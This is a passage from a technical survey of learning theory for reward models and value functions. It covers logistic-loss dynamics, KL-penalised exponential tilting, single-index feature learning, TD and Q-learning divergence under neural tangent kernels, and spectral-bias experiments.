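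For a fixed kernel, the effect of the new loss can be worked out from the equation for gradient flow. Write each training pair zⱼ with the winner first. The difference D at any pair z then changes as

dD(z)/dt = (1/n) Σⱼ K_pair(z, zⱼ) [1 − P(zⱼ)].

The equation is the same as for squared error, except that 1 − P replaces the gap between label and prediction. At the start of training, D is zero and P is one half. Near that point, −log P equals (D − 2)²/8 plus a constant, up to terms of third order. Early training is therefore close to kernel regression with a target lead of 2 for every winner, running at a quarter of the usual speed. The order claim still holds at this stage, with the eigenvalues of the kernel on pairs.

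The logistic and squared-error losses behave differently as the scores spread out. Under the logistic loss, a pair whose winner leads by 4 points has 1 − P of only 0.02, so it has almost no further influence, whereas squared error would pull that lead back towards its target of 2. Near the end of training, each pair's weight is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for tied scores and about 0.02 for a lead of 4. The eigenfunctions that govern late training are therefore those of a distribution concentrated on pairs with similar scores. Which pairs these are depends on the learned reward, so the formulas for κ and the learning curve don't apply unchanged.

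Logistic loss can also leave the scale of the reward undetermined. Suppose one feature decides every comparison and always differs by one unit. Its weight w follows dw/dt = 1/(1 + eʷ) and grows without limit, reaching about 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000. A flexible kernel without a ridge behaves similarly on almost any finite set of comparisons, because it contains a function that scores every recorded winner above its loser, including winners that people picked by mistake. The scale of the scores then depends on when training stops or on how large the ridge is. This scale matters because policy optimisation divides the scores by β, so doubling every score difference has the same effect as halving β.

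### Exponential tilting

Written out for one prompt, with π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy, the penalised objective of policy optimisation is

E_π[R] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)].

To show that the standard solution maximises this, write that solution as

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting log π_ref = log π* − R/β + log Z turns the objective into

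β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The term β log Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*, which is obtained by exponential tilting. Adding an offset c(x) to every score on a prompt multiplies both the numerator of π* and Z by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. The offset, which comparisons cannot determine, therefore has no effect on the best policy.

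Errors that vary between answers do have an effect, and the two-feature example shows its size. The true reward there was x₁ + x₂ and the learned reward was 0.99x₁ + 0.5x₂. Suppose both features are Gaussian and the reference policy produces options with the same spread as the training data. Tilting a Gaussian by exp(w·x/β) leaves its covariance Σ unchanged and moves its mean by Σw/β, which here is (0.99/β, 0.005/β). The true reward therefore rises by 0.995/β. Tilting by the true reward would raise it by 1.01/β, so tilting by the learned reward gives 98.5% of the ideal gain, even though its weight on x₂ is half what it should be. If the two policies had the same KL divergence from the reference, the figure would be 99.9%.

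The loss is small because x₂ hardly varies under the reference policy. Moving the mean by a distance m increases the KL divergence by m²/2 along x₁ and by 50m² along x₂. The low variance that made the weight on x₂ hard to learn also makes the KL divergence grow faster when the policy moves in that direction.

This protection disappears without the penalty. Suppose the policy must give up 1.5 units of x₂ for each unit of x₁ it gains, as in the harmful option (1, −1.5). Each unit of x₁ then raises the learned reward by 0.24 and lowers the true reward by 0.5. With the penalty at β = 1, the optimal shift in the policy's mean is about 0.001 units, which lowers the true reward by 0.0005. Without the penalty, the policy shifts as far as the available options allow, and each unit still lowers the true reward by 0.5.

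The penalty also protects less if the reference policy's distribution differs from that of the reward model's training data. If both features have variance 1 under the reference policy, optimising the learned reward raises the true reward by 1.49/β, compared with 2/β for optimising the true reward directly, so the shortfall grows from 1.5% to about 25%. A low β is risky even when the two distributions match. At β = 0.1, the tilted policy's average x₁ is 9.9, almost ten standard deviations above the training average. The calculation holds only if the true reward is still linear that far out.

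### A reward that depends on one hidden direction

In the two-feature example, the kernel already had the features that mattered, whereas a reward model has to learn which combinations of its many numerical inputs matter. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) analyses this feature learning together with the policy optimisation that follows.

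Their input x, which stands for a prompt and an answer, has d independent coordinates, each a standard Gaussian. The true reward is

r*(x) = h(θ·x),

where θ is an unknown direction of length 1 and h is a function of a single number, called the link function. Theorists call this a Gaussian single-index model. The learner sees r*(x) plus bounded noise, and has to find both θ and h.

A fixed kernel that treats all directions alike is bad at learning functions of θ·x, because it gives a quartic function of θ·x the same eigenvalue as a quartic function of any other direction. With 100 coordinates, there are about 4.4 million different products of degree four. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved that every such kernel needs roughly dᵏ samples to learn a target of degree k on a sphere. The result covers the tangent kernel of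 a fully connected network of any depth, given the usual Gaussian initial weights. Tuning the kernel or the ridge does not solve the problem, since *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proves a lower bound for every kernel of this kind at any sample size and any ridge. Yet in principle about d samples are enough to find θ, which consists of only d numbers.

Ghorbani and colleagues also simulated the gap. In 30 and 50 dimensions, a two-layer network in its lazy approximation predicted a cubic target no better than a constant would. Ordinary two-layer networks had much lower error when the researchers used knowledge of the target to choose the first-layer weights. So a suitable network exists, but they didn't test here whether training would find it.

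The handicap is smaller when the inputs have structure. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) replaces d in the sample count with an effective dimension, which can be much lower than d if the inputs vary mainly in a few directions and the target depends on those directions. The tangent kernel of a pretrained language model is also unlikely to treat all directions alike.

### The information and generative exponents

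Whether gradient descent finds θ depends on the link function. Hermite polynomials are the natural basis for expanding it because they are uncorrelated under a standard Gaussian. The ones needed here are He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1 and He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

A neuron starts with a random direction, whose overlap with θ is typically about 1/√d, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions. The signal from the degree-k part of h is proportional to the kth power of this overlap, which is 0.1 for a linear part, 0.01 for a quadratic part and 0.0001 for a quartic part. The lowest-degree nonconstant part of h therefore dominates early training, and its degree is called the information exponent.

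Consider the link

h(z) = −z⁴ + 6z² − 3 = −He₄(z).

The reward is −3 at z = 0, peaks at 6 when z is about ±1.73, and falls without limit beyond that. Its information exponent is 4, so a neuron starting at random gets almost no signal from the raw labels. But squaring the labels gives

h² = 24 + 96He₂ + 72He₄ + 16He₆ + He₈,

which contains a quadratic part. The generative exponent, which *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) introduced, is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. For this link it is 2. It can't be 1, because h has the same value at z and −z, and so does every transformation of it.

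Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) showed in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that taking two gradient steps on the same examples has a similar effect to deliberately squaring the labels, because the second step passes the label through the derivative of the neuron's activation function. They trained a network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on a cubic Hermite target. With reused data, the network reached a low test error using a number of samples roughly proportional to the input dimension d. With fresh data at every step, it failed to find the target's direction even with a much larger sample.

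Higuchi and colleagues get the same effect by giving each sample a weight of exp(y/β₁), where y is its reward label. The signal then comes from

y exp(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + …,

which includes the square. For the quartic link, the sample sizes scale as follows, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on β₁.

| Learner | Samples | With d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel that treats all directions alike | d⁴ | 100 million |
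| One pass of gradient descent on raw labels | d³ | 1 million |
| Gradient descent with reward weighting or reused samples | d | 100 |

The constants may be large, so the last column illustrates the scaling and is not a forecast. But it contradicts the order of learning that the initial kernel would predict. That kernel needs about d² samples to learn any quadratic and far more to learn this quartic. A network that finds the hidden direction can learn the quartic from fewer samples than the kernel needs for the quadratic.

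Lee and colleagues show that a polynomial link has generative exponent 1, or 2 if it is symmetric about zero. Other links can be harder to learn. For example, x² exp(−x²) has exponent 4 (*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, 2026). Heavy label noise can also make some links with exponent 2 hard to learn (*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, 2026).

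### Two stages and two temperatures

The reward model that Higuchi and colleagues study is a two-layer network,

r(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

with N neurons and a polynomial activation function s. Training has two stages, each with its own temperature.

In the feature-learning stage, the output weights aⱼ stay at their random initial values, the biases bⱼ are zero, and gradient descent rotates the directions wⱼ using one fresh sample per step. Each sample has weight exp(y/β₁). If β₁ is very low, a few high-reward samples dominate the updates before the network has found the relevant direction. If β₁ is very high, all samples have nearly equal weight and the benefit of the exponential transformation disappears.

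The recovery theorem makes this precise. Let p be the generative exponent and I the smallest power of h that achieves it. For the quartic link, both are 2. For any β₁ above a threshold that doesn't depend on d, a constant fraction of the neurons find θ with high probability. Up to logarithms, their overlap with θ becomes substantial after

β₁^(2(I−1)) · d^max(p−1, 1)

steps, and exceeds 1 − ε after about β₁^(2(I−1)) · d/ε² more. With the quartic link, each of these times is proportional to β₁²d, so doubling the temperature quadruples the number of samples. An earlier analysis with a similar weighting needed a temperature that grew with the logarithm of d, which would gradually have weakened the signal it relied on.

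The fitting stage keeps the directions fixed, gives each neuron a random bias, and sets the output weights by ridge regression on new samples. Ridge regression on fixed features is kernel regression, so fixed-kernel theory applies again, but to a kernel that training has built around θ. The regression weights each sample by exp(y/β₂), where β₂ is the temperature at which the policy will use the reward. This weighting concentrates the fit on the high-reward inputs that the tilted policy will produce. β₂ can be much lower than β₁, which resembles the practice of starting with a strong KL penalty and relaxing it later.

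### From an error in the reward to a loss of value

Tilting magnifies errors on high-scoring inputs, so Higuchi and colleagues bound the gap in true reward between an ideal tilted policy and the policy that the learned reward produces. The gap comes from errors in the learned reward, from cutting off extreme inputs, and from using a different temperature from the ideal policy's.

The effect of temperature depends on the shape of the reward's peak. For the quartic link, whose peaks are quadratic, the ideal policy's average reward is about 6 − β/2 when the temperature β is low, so lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the average reward by about 0.05.

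The cutoff is there because the learned polynomial could rise without limit far from the data, even though the true reward is bounded above. The analysis therefore evaluates the policies only inside a ball of fixed radius, measured in the directions that affect the true or learned reward. This seriously limits the claim about inputs outside the data, because it excludes the extreme inputs on which a learned reward would be most likely to fail.

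For the error in the learned reward, imagine changing the reward gradually from r* to the learned reward r* + e. The average true reward of the tilted policy changes at the rate

Cov(r*, e)/β₂,

where the covariance is under the policy at that point on the path. In the two-feature example, e is −0.01x₁ − 0.5x₂, and its covariance with x₁ + x₂ is about −0.015 throughout. The total loss is 0.015/β, which is exactly the difference between 1.01/β and 0.995/β. An error therefore costs true reward to the extent that it runs against the true reward among the options the policy produces. A constant error costs nothing.

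The theorem bounds this loss by a product of three factors: 2/β₂ times the largest size of the true reward inside the ball, the weighted prediction error with any constant removed, and a coverage factor. Coverage measures how well the fitting distribution includes the policies along the path. If the learned policy moves to inputs that had almost no weight in the fit, the coverage factor becomes large and the bound is of little use.

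When the reward has quadratic peaks, the prediction error contributes

β₂^(−1.75) (1/N + ε) + β₂^(−1.375) (Tδ)^(−1/4),

multiplied by the coverage factor and the size of the reward. Here T is the number of samples in the fitting stage, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4δ. Halving β₂ multiplies the contribution from imperfect features by about 3.4 and the contribution from limited data by about 2.6. Because the data term shrinks only as the fourth root of T, offsetting that increase takes about 45 times as many samples, even if coverage stays the same.

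### Weighting by an imperfect proxy

In practice, a developer would be more likely to compute the weights from an existing reward model than from the true labels, so Higuchi and colleagues also analyse weights of exp(r₀(x)/β₂), where r₀ is a fixed proxy. In their simplest version, r₀ is the network with the output weights it had before the fitting stage.

The proxy introduces an extra factor, which bounds how many times more likely an input can become when the proxy tilts the reference distribution. If this factor is large, the weights may concentrate on a narrow region where the proxy gives high scores. The regression then mainly fits that region and has fewer effective samples elsewhere. Its errors elsewhere matter if the final policy leaves the region.

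In the worst case, the two terms of the bound become β₂^(−1−k/2) and β₂^(−1−k/4), where k is the number of dimensions that θ and the neurons' directions span. With k = 10, halving β₂ multiplies the feature term by 64 and the data term by about 11. Offsetting the increase in the data term would take about 16,000 times as many samples, compared with 45 times as many for weights based on the labels. The exponents are smaller if the proxy has a single well-behaved peak. These figures come from upper bounds, so the true losses may be far smaller.

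The bound suggests a way to choose β₂. Among the temperatures that keep the learning error within a given tolerance, the best choice is the one with the smallest combined penalty from temperature mismatch and truncation. More samples and better features widen the range of acceptable temperatures, while a poor proxy narrows it. Higuchi and colleagues propose this as a statistical mechanism behind overoptimisation, but their paper contains no experiments.

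### What the single-index analysis leaves out

The theorem covers two layers trained one after the other from random directions, whereas large reward models have many layers, which usually train together and start from a language model. Pretraining may already have found directions close to θ. If so, the slow initial search would matter less and the fitting stage would be more relevant. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a three-layer network can also learn single-index targets from about d samples, but it too relies on a specially designed training procedure.

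The theorem covers only polynomial links that are bounded above, and this restriction keeps the generative exponent at 2 or less. A reward with a link like x² exp(−x²) would fall outside the theorem and could take far more data to learn. Real rewards probably also depend on several directions.

The analysis uses numerical labels, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons. A comparison has only two outcomes, so transforming its label, for example by squaring it, can only shift and rescale it. But the Bradley–Terry rule already applies a nonlinear function to the reward when it generates the comparison. With the quartic link, the probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn opponent has a quadratic part, so comparisons should also provide a signal of degree two. This argument covers only the start of training and is much weaker than a recovery theorem for comparisons.

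The assumption of independent Gaussian inputs matters most for behaviour out of distribution. Under this assumption, training inputs vary equally in every direction and no feature predicts any other, so the data contain no shortcuts and enough samples determine the reward everywhere. In the long-answer case, length and quality rise together, so a network that learns a single useful direction could learn length, quality or a mixture of the two. The theorem shows that a network can learn a direction that the data identify, but it doesn't cover data that several directions fit equally well.

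## Theory of value functions trained on their own predictions

The recorded choices that train a reward model stay the same throughout training, whereas the target in TD learning, r + γV(s′), includes the network's own estimate.

In kernel regression, the prediction at an input without a label has no effect on the fit anywhere else. TD learning uses the network's own predictions as targets, so an error at one state spreads to the states that lead to it. Suppose the network overestimates a rarely visited state by 4 points and training never corrects this. With γ = 0.9, the state before it settles 3.6 points too high, the state before that 3.24, and a state ten steps back 1.4. With γ = 0.99, the state ten steps back is still 3.6 points too high. Even if the data cover these earlier states well, more visits only fit the wrong target more closely. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*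 (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) describes this effect for a lookup table, where an entry that the data never update keeps its starting value.

With a kernel, an update at one state also changes the estimates at other states. For a fixed policy, let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states, R the expected reward in each state, and D a diagonal matrix of how often the data visit each state. Under gradient flow,

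dV/dt = KD(R + γPV − V).

The true value V* satisfies V* = R + γPV*, so the error e = V − V* follows

de/dt = −KD(I − γP)e.

Regression on the true values would give the same equation without the factor I − γP. That factor changes the order of learning and can make the error grow.

### The TD matrix

Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, derived learning curves for the case where the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, V(s) = w·ψ(s). The policy is fixed, and each update uses B freshly sampled trajectories. Let Σ̄ be the average of ψ(sₜ)ψ(sₜ)ᵀ, which records how the features vary together at one moment, and let Σ̄₊ be the average of ψ(sₜ)ψ(sₜ₊₁)ᵀ, which relates the features at one step to those at the next. The average weights then follow

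wₙ₊₁ = wₙ + ηA(w_TD − wₙ), with A = Σ̄ − γΣ̄₊,

where η is the learning rate and w_TD is the point at which learning settles. When γ is zero, A is just the covariance matrix Σ̄, and the order of learning is the one for ordinary regression.

In the two-feature example, x₁ and x₂ had variances 1 and 0.01, so regression learns the weight on x₁ a hundred times faster. The extra term can remove this difference. If x₁ drifts slowly along each trajectory, with a correlation of 0.99 between successive steps, and x₂ changes sign at every step, then with γ = 0.99 the eigenvalues of A are 1 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199 for x₁ and 0.01 × (1 + 0.99) = 0.0199 for x₂. TD therefore learns both weights at the same speed. It learns the weight on x₁ slowly because raising the estimate at one state raises its target by almost as much, so the gap between them shrinks very little.

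The eigenvalues of A can also be complex, because Σ̄₊ need not be symmetric. For example, if an agent moves a quarter of the way round a circular track at each step, its features are the cosine and sine of its position, and γ = 0.9, then the eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 0.45i. Each update multiplies the error in component k by 1 − ηαₖ, where αₖ is the component's eigenvalue. The magnitude of this factor sets the speed of learning, and its angle makes the error rotate as it shrinks, so an overestimate can move from one side of the track to another. Kernel regression has only real eigenvalues, so its components shrink without rotating.

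Bordelon and colleagues compare tasks using cumulative power. This measure adapts Canatar and colleagues' task-model alignment by replacing the kernel's eigenfunctions with the eigenvectors of A, ordered from fastest to slowest. In a simulated two-dimensional space, cumulative power rose faster for a dense reward than for a sparse one, and the value error also fell faster for the dense reward.

A developer can change this ranking without changing the task. Adding g(s) − γg(s′) to every reward, for any function g, raises the value of each state by exactly g(s), which the developer can subtract afterwards. Bordelon and colleagues showed that learning speeds up if g shifts the target weights towards high-variance features. The ranking for TD therefore depends on how the rewards are specified, as well as on the kernel and the states visited.

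Sampling noise has a more lasting effect in TD learning than in regression. Stochastic gradient descent on a regression problem can reach zero error if the labels contain no noise and the features can express the target, because the updates vanish as the fit improves. In TD learning with random transitions, the target γV(s′) varies from one trajectory to the next even when V is exactly right. With a constant learning rate η and batch size B, the value error therefore levels off at a plateau of order ηγ²/B. Lowering the learning rate during training removes the plateau, but lowering it too quickly stops learning before the error has fallen.

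The derivation replaces the real features with Gaussian ones that have the same means and correlations. Bordelon and colleagues tested this on an agent moving randomly on a two-dimensional grid, with features that each respond to one small area. The value errors with the real features and with the Gaussian substitutes both closely matched the formula's predictions. The theory assumes large batches but remained accurate with a single trajectory per update. With only a few features, the Gaussian substitution could fail noticeably. In MountainCar, a standard control task, the plateaus also scaled with the learning rate and batch size as predicted.

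These results assume fixed features and a fixed policy. Bordelon and colleagues note that the theory can describe networks in the lazy regime but not networks that adapt their features to the reward, as those in most deep reinforcement learning do. The theory also leaves out the feedback that arises when a better value estimate changes the policy and therefore the states the agent visits.

### Values are smooth along the dynamics

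If there are more features than states, and the data visit every state, TD settles on the true values whatever the kernel. The kernel then affects only how fast each part of the value is learned, so it matters whether the true value is a simple function. Writing the value as a sum over future steps gives

V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + …

Let v be an eigenfunction of P with eigenvalue μ, so that the average of v over the next state is μ times its present value. If the reward contains one unit of v, the value contains 1 + γμ + γ²μ² + … = 1/(1 − γμ) units. With γ = 0.99:

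| μ | Expected change over one step | Units in the value | Speed of TD with a lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | halves | 1.98 | 0.505 |
| −0.5 | halves and changes sign | 0.67 | 1.495 |

If a reward has equal amounts of the first and last components, the first is therefore about 150 times larger than the last in the value function. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) measures smoothness by the difference between a function at one state and its expectation at the next state. For an eigenfunction v with eigenvalue μ, this difference is (1 − μ)v. Value functions are smoother than rewards by this measure.

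Repeating each action k times smooths the value function further, as Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction*. In the simplest case, this replaces each eigenvalue μ with μᵏ, so with k = 5 an eigenvalue of 0.9 becomes 0.59 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.03. They describe this as a low-pass filter. A discount factor close to 1 also concentrates the value in the smoothest components, but they found that it makes learning from the network's own predictions less stable.

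The last column of the table shows that TD learns larger components more slowly. Lyle and colleagues showed that, for a lookup table updated equally often at every state, the error in each component shrinks as exp(−(1 − γμ)t). Starting from zero, by t = 1 the estimate contains 78% of the component with μ = −0.5 and 1% of the component with μ = 1. Those percentages amount to 0.52 and 0.995 units, so the early estimate looks much more like the reward than the value. Regression on the observed total reward would learn all the components of a lookup table at the same speed.

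A kernel that is smooth along the dynamics has the opposite effect, since it speeds up learning of the components that the factor I − γP slows down. The outcome depends on the product of the kernel matrix and I − γP, which generally has different eigenvectors from either matrix. Lyle and colleagues conclude that, with a smooth kernel, the components the kernel could generalise best appear late in the estimates at the training states. Stopping kernel regression early gives a simplified version of the target, whereas stopping TD learning early may give values that leave out most of the long-term future.

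### Why values can be rough in the network's inputs

Two states can be close together in a network's inputs, such as a robot's joint positions or the pixels of a screen, and so similar under the kernel, but have very different futures. For example, two points on either side of a thin wall have almost the same coordinates, but one may be a few steps from the goal while the other is a long walk around the wall.

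*On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) discusses an extreme case with a fixed policy. The state x lies between 0 and 1, the reward is x, and the next state is 4x(1 − x). Although the reward is simple, the value function is nowhere differentiable for any γ of at least 1/2, so its graph is jagged at every scale.

We can see why by writing x as (1 − cos θ)/2. One step of the dynamics doubles θ, so the reward n steps ahead is (1 − cos 2ⁿθ)/2. The value function is a sum of these waves, and each step doubles the frequency and multiplies the amplitude by γ. With γ = 0.8, the wave ten steps ahead has 1,024 times the original frequency but still has 11% of the amplitude. The kernel eigenvalues of a two-layer ReLU network on a circle fall as the inverse square of the frequency, so regression would take about a million times as long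 to learn this wave as the original one.

How rough a value function can be depends on how fast nearby states move apart. Suppose the distance between two nearby states grows by at most a factor of L per step. If the reward is itself suitably smooth and L is below 1/γ, Harder and Peitz show that the difference in value is at most proportional to the distance between the states. If L is above 1/γ, the bound is instead proportional to the distance raised to the power

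β = ln(1/γ)/ln L.

With L = 2 and γ = 0.99, β is about 0.0145, so bringing two states a million times closer together lowers the bound on their difference in value by only 18%. This is a worst case, but *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) describes exponential separation of nearby trajectories as typical of many continuous-control environments.

Other features of a task can keep its values smooth. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) gives the example of a constant cost, which makes all trajectories equally good however chaotic the dynamics are. Random disturbances also smooth the values by averaging over nearby futures. Harder and Peitz proved that adding a little Gaussian noise at every step makes the value differentiable if the reward is bounded and differentiable. Low frequency in the inputs is therefore a reasonable guess for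 some value functions but not others, and knowing the reward alone is not enough to tell which.

### What the maximum adds

Q-learning is a form of TD learning that estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Its target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The maximum of two smooth functions has a kink wherever they cross, and each application of the target carries the kinks at later states back to earlier ones.

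*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) constructs a task whose best policy is extremely complicated. The state is a number between 0 and 1. One action doubles it and drops the whole-number part, which shifts its binary digits one place to the left. The other action does the same and then adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The reward approximately equals the first binary digit, so the agent earns more by placing 1s where they will later become the first digit.

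The dynamics of each action consist of at most three straight pieces, but the best policy depends on digit H + 1 and has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces. That is 2,048 pieces with γ = 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ with γ = 0.99. Even always taking the first action would give a jagged value function. Maximising over actions also requires the policy to respond to this fine detail, and Dong and colleagues proved that any piecewise linear policy earning at least 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. In randomly generated tasks of a similar kind, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, found that high frequencies made up a larger part of the optimal values as γ or the horizon increased.

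Taking the maximum also turns random errors into an upward bias. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The larger of the two estimates averages 0.5. If the same thing happened at every later step, with γ = 0.99, the discounted overestimates would add up to 49.5. A kernel whose estimates for unfamiliar actions are too high as often as too low could therefore produce values that are far too high.

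### Freezing the targets

A common way to stabilise Q-learning is to compute the targets from an older copy of the network, called the target network, which is updated only occasionally. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, used this to derive an exact formula for an infinitely wide ReLU network. While the target network is frozen, the targets are fixed numbers, and training on them is kernel regression by gradient flow.

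Let X be the current batch of state–action pairs, y their frozen targets, Q_b the estimate when the batch began and τ the time since then. The estimate at any input x is

Q(x) = Q_b(x) + K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹[I − exp(−τK(X, X))][y − Q_b(X)].

The first bracket gives the share of each component that training has fitted so far, which is larger for components with larger eigenvalues. The remaining kernel terms extend the correction from the batch to x. For each new batch, the same formula applies from the new starting point. St-Arnaud and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant across batches at infinite width, so the final function depends on the order and content of the batches but not on any change in the network's features.

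The order claim therefore holds exactly within each batch, but it applies to the frozen targets rather than the final value. In the corridor where only the last step gives a reward, an estimate that starts at zero has a first target of 1 at the last step and 0 everywhere else. A smooth kernel learns this spike slowly, even though the true value declines gradually with distance from the reward. Each update of the target network then passes the reward back by one step. If training has only brought the last step's estimate to 0.8 when the target network is updated, the step before it gets a target of 0.72 instead of 0.9.

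The formula assumes that each action has a single, certain outcome. St-Arnaud and colleagues tested it in DoorKey, a grid world where an agent must pick up a key and unlock a door to reach its goal, with extra rewards for the intermediate steps. They used the formula in place of a network, training repeatedly on samples from a fixed store of experience before collecting more. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell to nearly zero. The formula can therefore fit changing data, but the training loss doesn't measure how accurate its values are for states outside the store.

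They also used the formula to choose what to explore, with an optimisation program searching for state–action pairs that had extreme predicted values. On an 8 × 8 grid, after 1,000 learning steps, this raised the average score from 0 to 0.10 for standard deep Q-learning and from 0.74 to 1.02 for a variant with a softened maximum. The improvement suggests that the kernel's predictions can help find useful experience. It is weaker evidence that those predictions are right, since the search added pairs whose predictions had turned out to be wrong.

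### When similarity threatens convergence

Without frozen targets, a kernel that generalises widely can make learning unstable. Achiam and colleagues proved that Q-learning with a fixed kernel converges to the true optimal values if the learning rate is small enough and, for every state–action pair i,

(1 + γ) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Kᵢⱼ|dⱼ ≤ (1 − γ)Kᵢᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is how often pair i appears in the data, which must be above zero for every pair. With γ = 0.99, the similarities between a pair and all the others, weighted by frequency, can add up to only 0.5% of its similarity to itself. If there are 1,000 other pairs and all are equally common, the average similarity must be below about 0.000005. A kernel that meets this condition is close to a lookup table and generalises hardly at all.

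Achiam and colleagues call the condition "extremely restrictive". It is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, so learning can still succeed when a kernel violates it. Yang and colleagues found that the tangent kernels of both ReLU and tanh networks give high similarity to different inputs, so this theorem does not guarantee convergence for ordinary networks.

A single transition shows what can go wrong. Suppose the data contain only a step from s to u with a reward of 1, and nothing follows u, so the true value of s is 1. The data have no transition that starts from u, so the estimate there comes entirely from the kernel. If all estimates start at zero, V(u) = cV(s), where c = K(u, s)/K(s, s). The target for s is then 1 + γcV(s), and learning settles at

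V(s) = 1/(1 − γc).

With γ = 0.99, this gives 1 for c = 0, about 2 for c = 0.5, 9.2 for c = 0.9 and 100 for c = 1. When γc exceeds 1, each increase in V(s) raises its target by a larger amount, so the value grows without limit. A ReLU network without bias terms extrapolates linearly, so an input in the same direction as s but twice as far from the origin has c = 2, and TD learning diverges for any γ above 1/2. In regression, the same extrapolation only makes predictions inaccurate.

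Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, generalise this to many transitions. Let X be the state–action pairs in the data and X* the next states, each paired with the action that has the highest estimated value. Once these actions and the shape of the kernel have settled, learning diverges exactly when the matrix

γK(X*, X) − K(X, X)

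has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. The maximum makes this more likely in ReLU networks, whose kernel is largest for extreme inputs. Extreme actions get high estimates, become the chosen actions and so enter the targets.

In tests on standard control data, Yue and colleagues found that positive eigenvalues coincided with divergence across a range of discount factors. For a two-layer network, they fitted the predicted growth law to steps 450 to 500 and correctly forecast that training would fail at step 605. Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's activations, made the kernel's similarity between inputs fade with distance and kept the estimates stable. Their analysis does not cover slowly updated target networks or agents that keep collecting new data.

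A stable estimate can still be wrong. In the single-transition example, c = 0.9 gives a stable estimate of 9.2 for a state worth 1. Reducing the similarity c to 0.1 lowers the estimate to 1.1, but would make it far too low if u actually led to large rewards. *Sampling Complexity of TD and PPO in RKHS*, a 2025 analysis of kernel TD, proves convergence only on the states in the dataset, and extending the result to other states requires further assumptions about the kernel.

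## Experiments on ordinary networks: where the kernel account holds and fails

Learning from fixed labels is the easiest test for the kernel account, because the targets do not move as they do in TD learning. Even there, the three claims do not hold equally well. Ordinary networks usually learn low frequencies first, but their predictions far from the data follow more than one pattern, and their kernels change a good deal during training.

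### Low frequencies come first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to fit a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The training data were 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The network fitted the lowest-frequency wave first and the highest-frequency wave last. In a second version, the amplitudes rose with frequency from 0.1 to 1, so the highest-frequency wave initially contributed a hundred times as much to the squared error as the lowest. The network still learned the low-frequency waves first.

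Kernel theory predicts that a component's amplitude doesn't affect how fast its error shrinks, because that rate depends on the component's eigenvalue. The network behaved as predicted, but no theorem guaranteed this, since the network was far from infinitely wide and Rahaman and colleagues trained it with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's steps separately.

A function's frequencies are hard to measure directly when its input is an image with 784 pixels, so Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the labels of handwritten digits as noise and varied its frequency. Low-frequency noise lowered the best validation performance. High-frequency noise hardly affected it, because the network learned the digits before the noise. They also split the network's output into the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel. The output was closest to the true labels at around step 200, after which the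 network began to fit the noise in the later eigenfunctions.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found the same bias in modern image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on the larger ImageNet. But changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A function that is smoother everywhere is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

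The bias also depends on the shape of the data. Rahaman and colleagues placed the inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and trained a network to fit waves along the curve. The preference for low frequencies weakened as the number of petals increased. With 20 petals, the distance from the centre rises and falls 20 times along the curve, but it is still a smooth function of position in the plane. A network can therefore fit a wave that varies quickly along the curve using a function that varies slowly across the plane. Similarly, a reward that appears to vary quickly from one answer to the next could be a slowly varying function of the network's inputs, if those inputs happen to track the variation.

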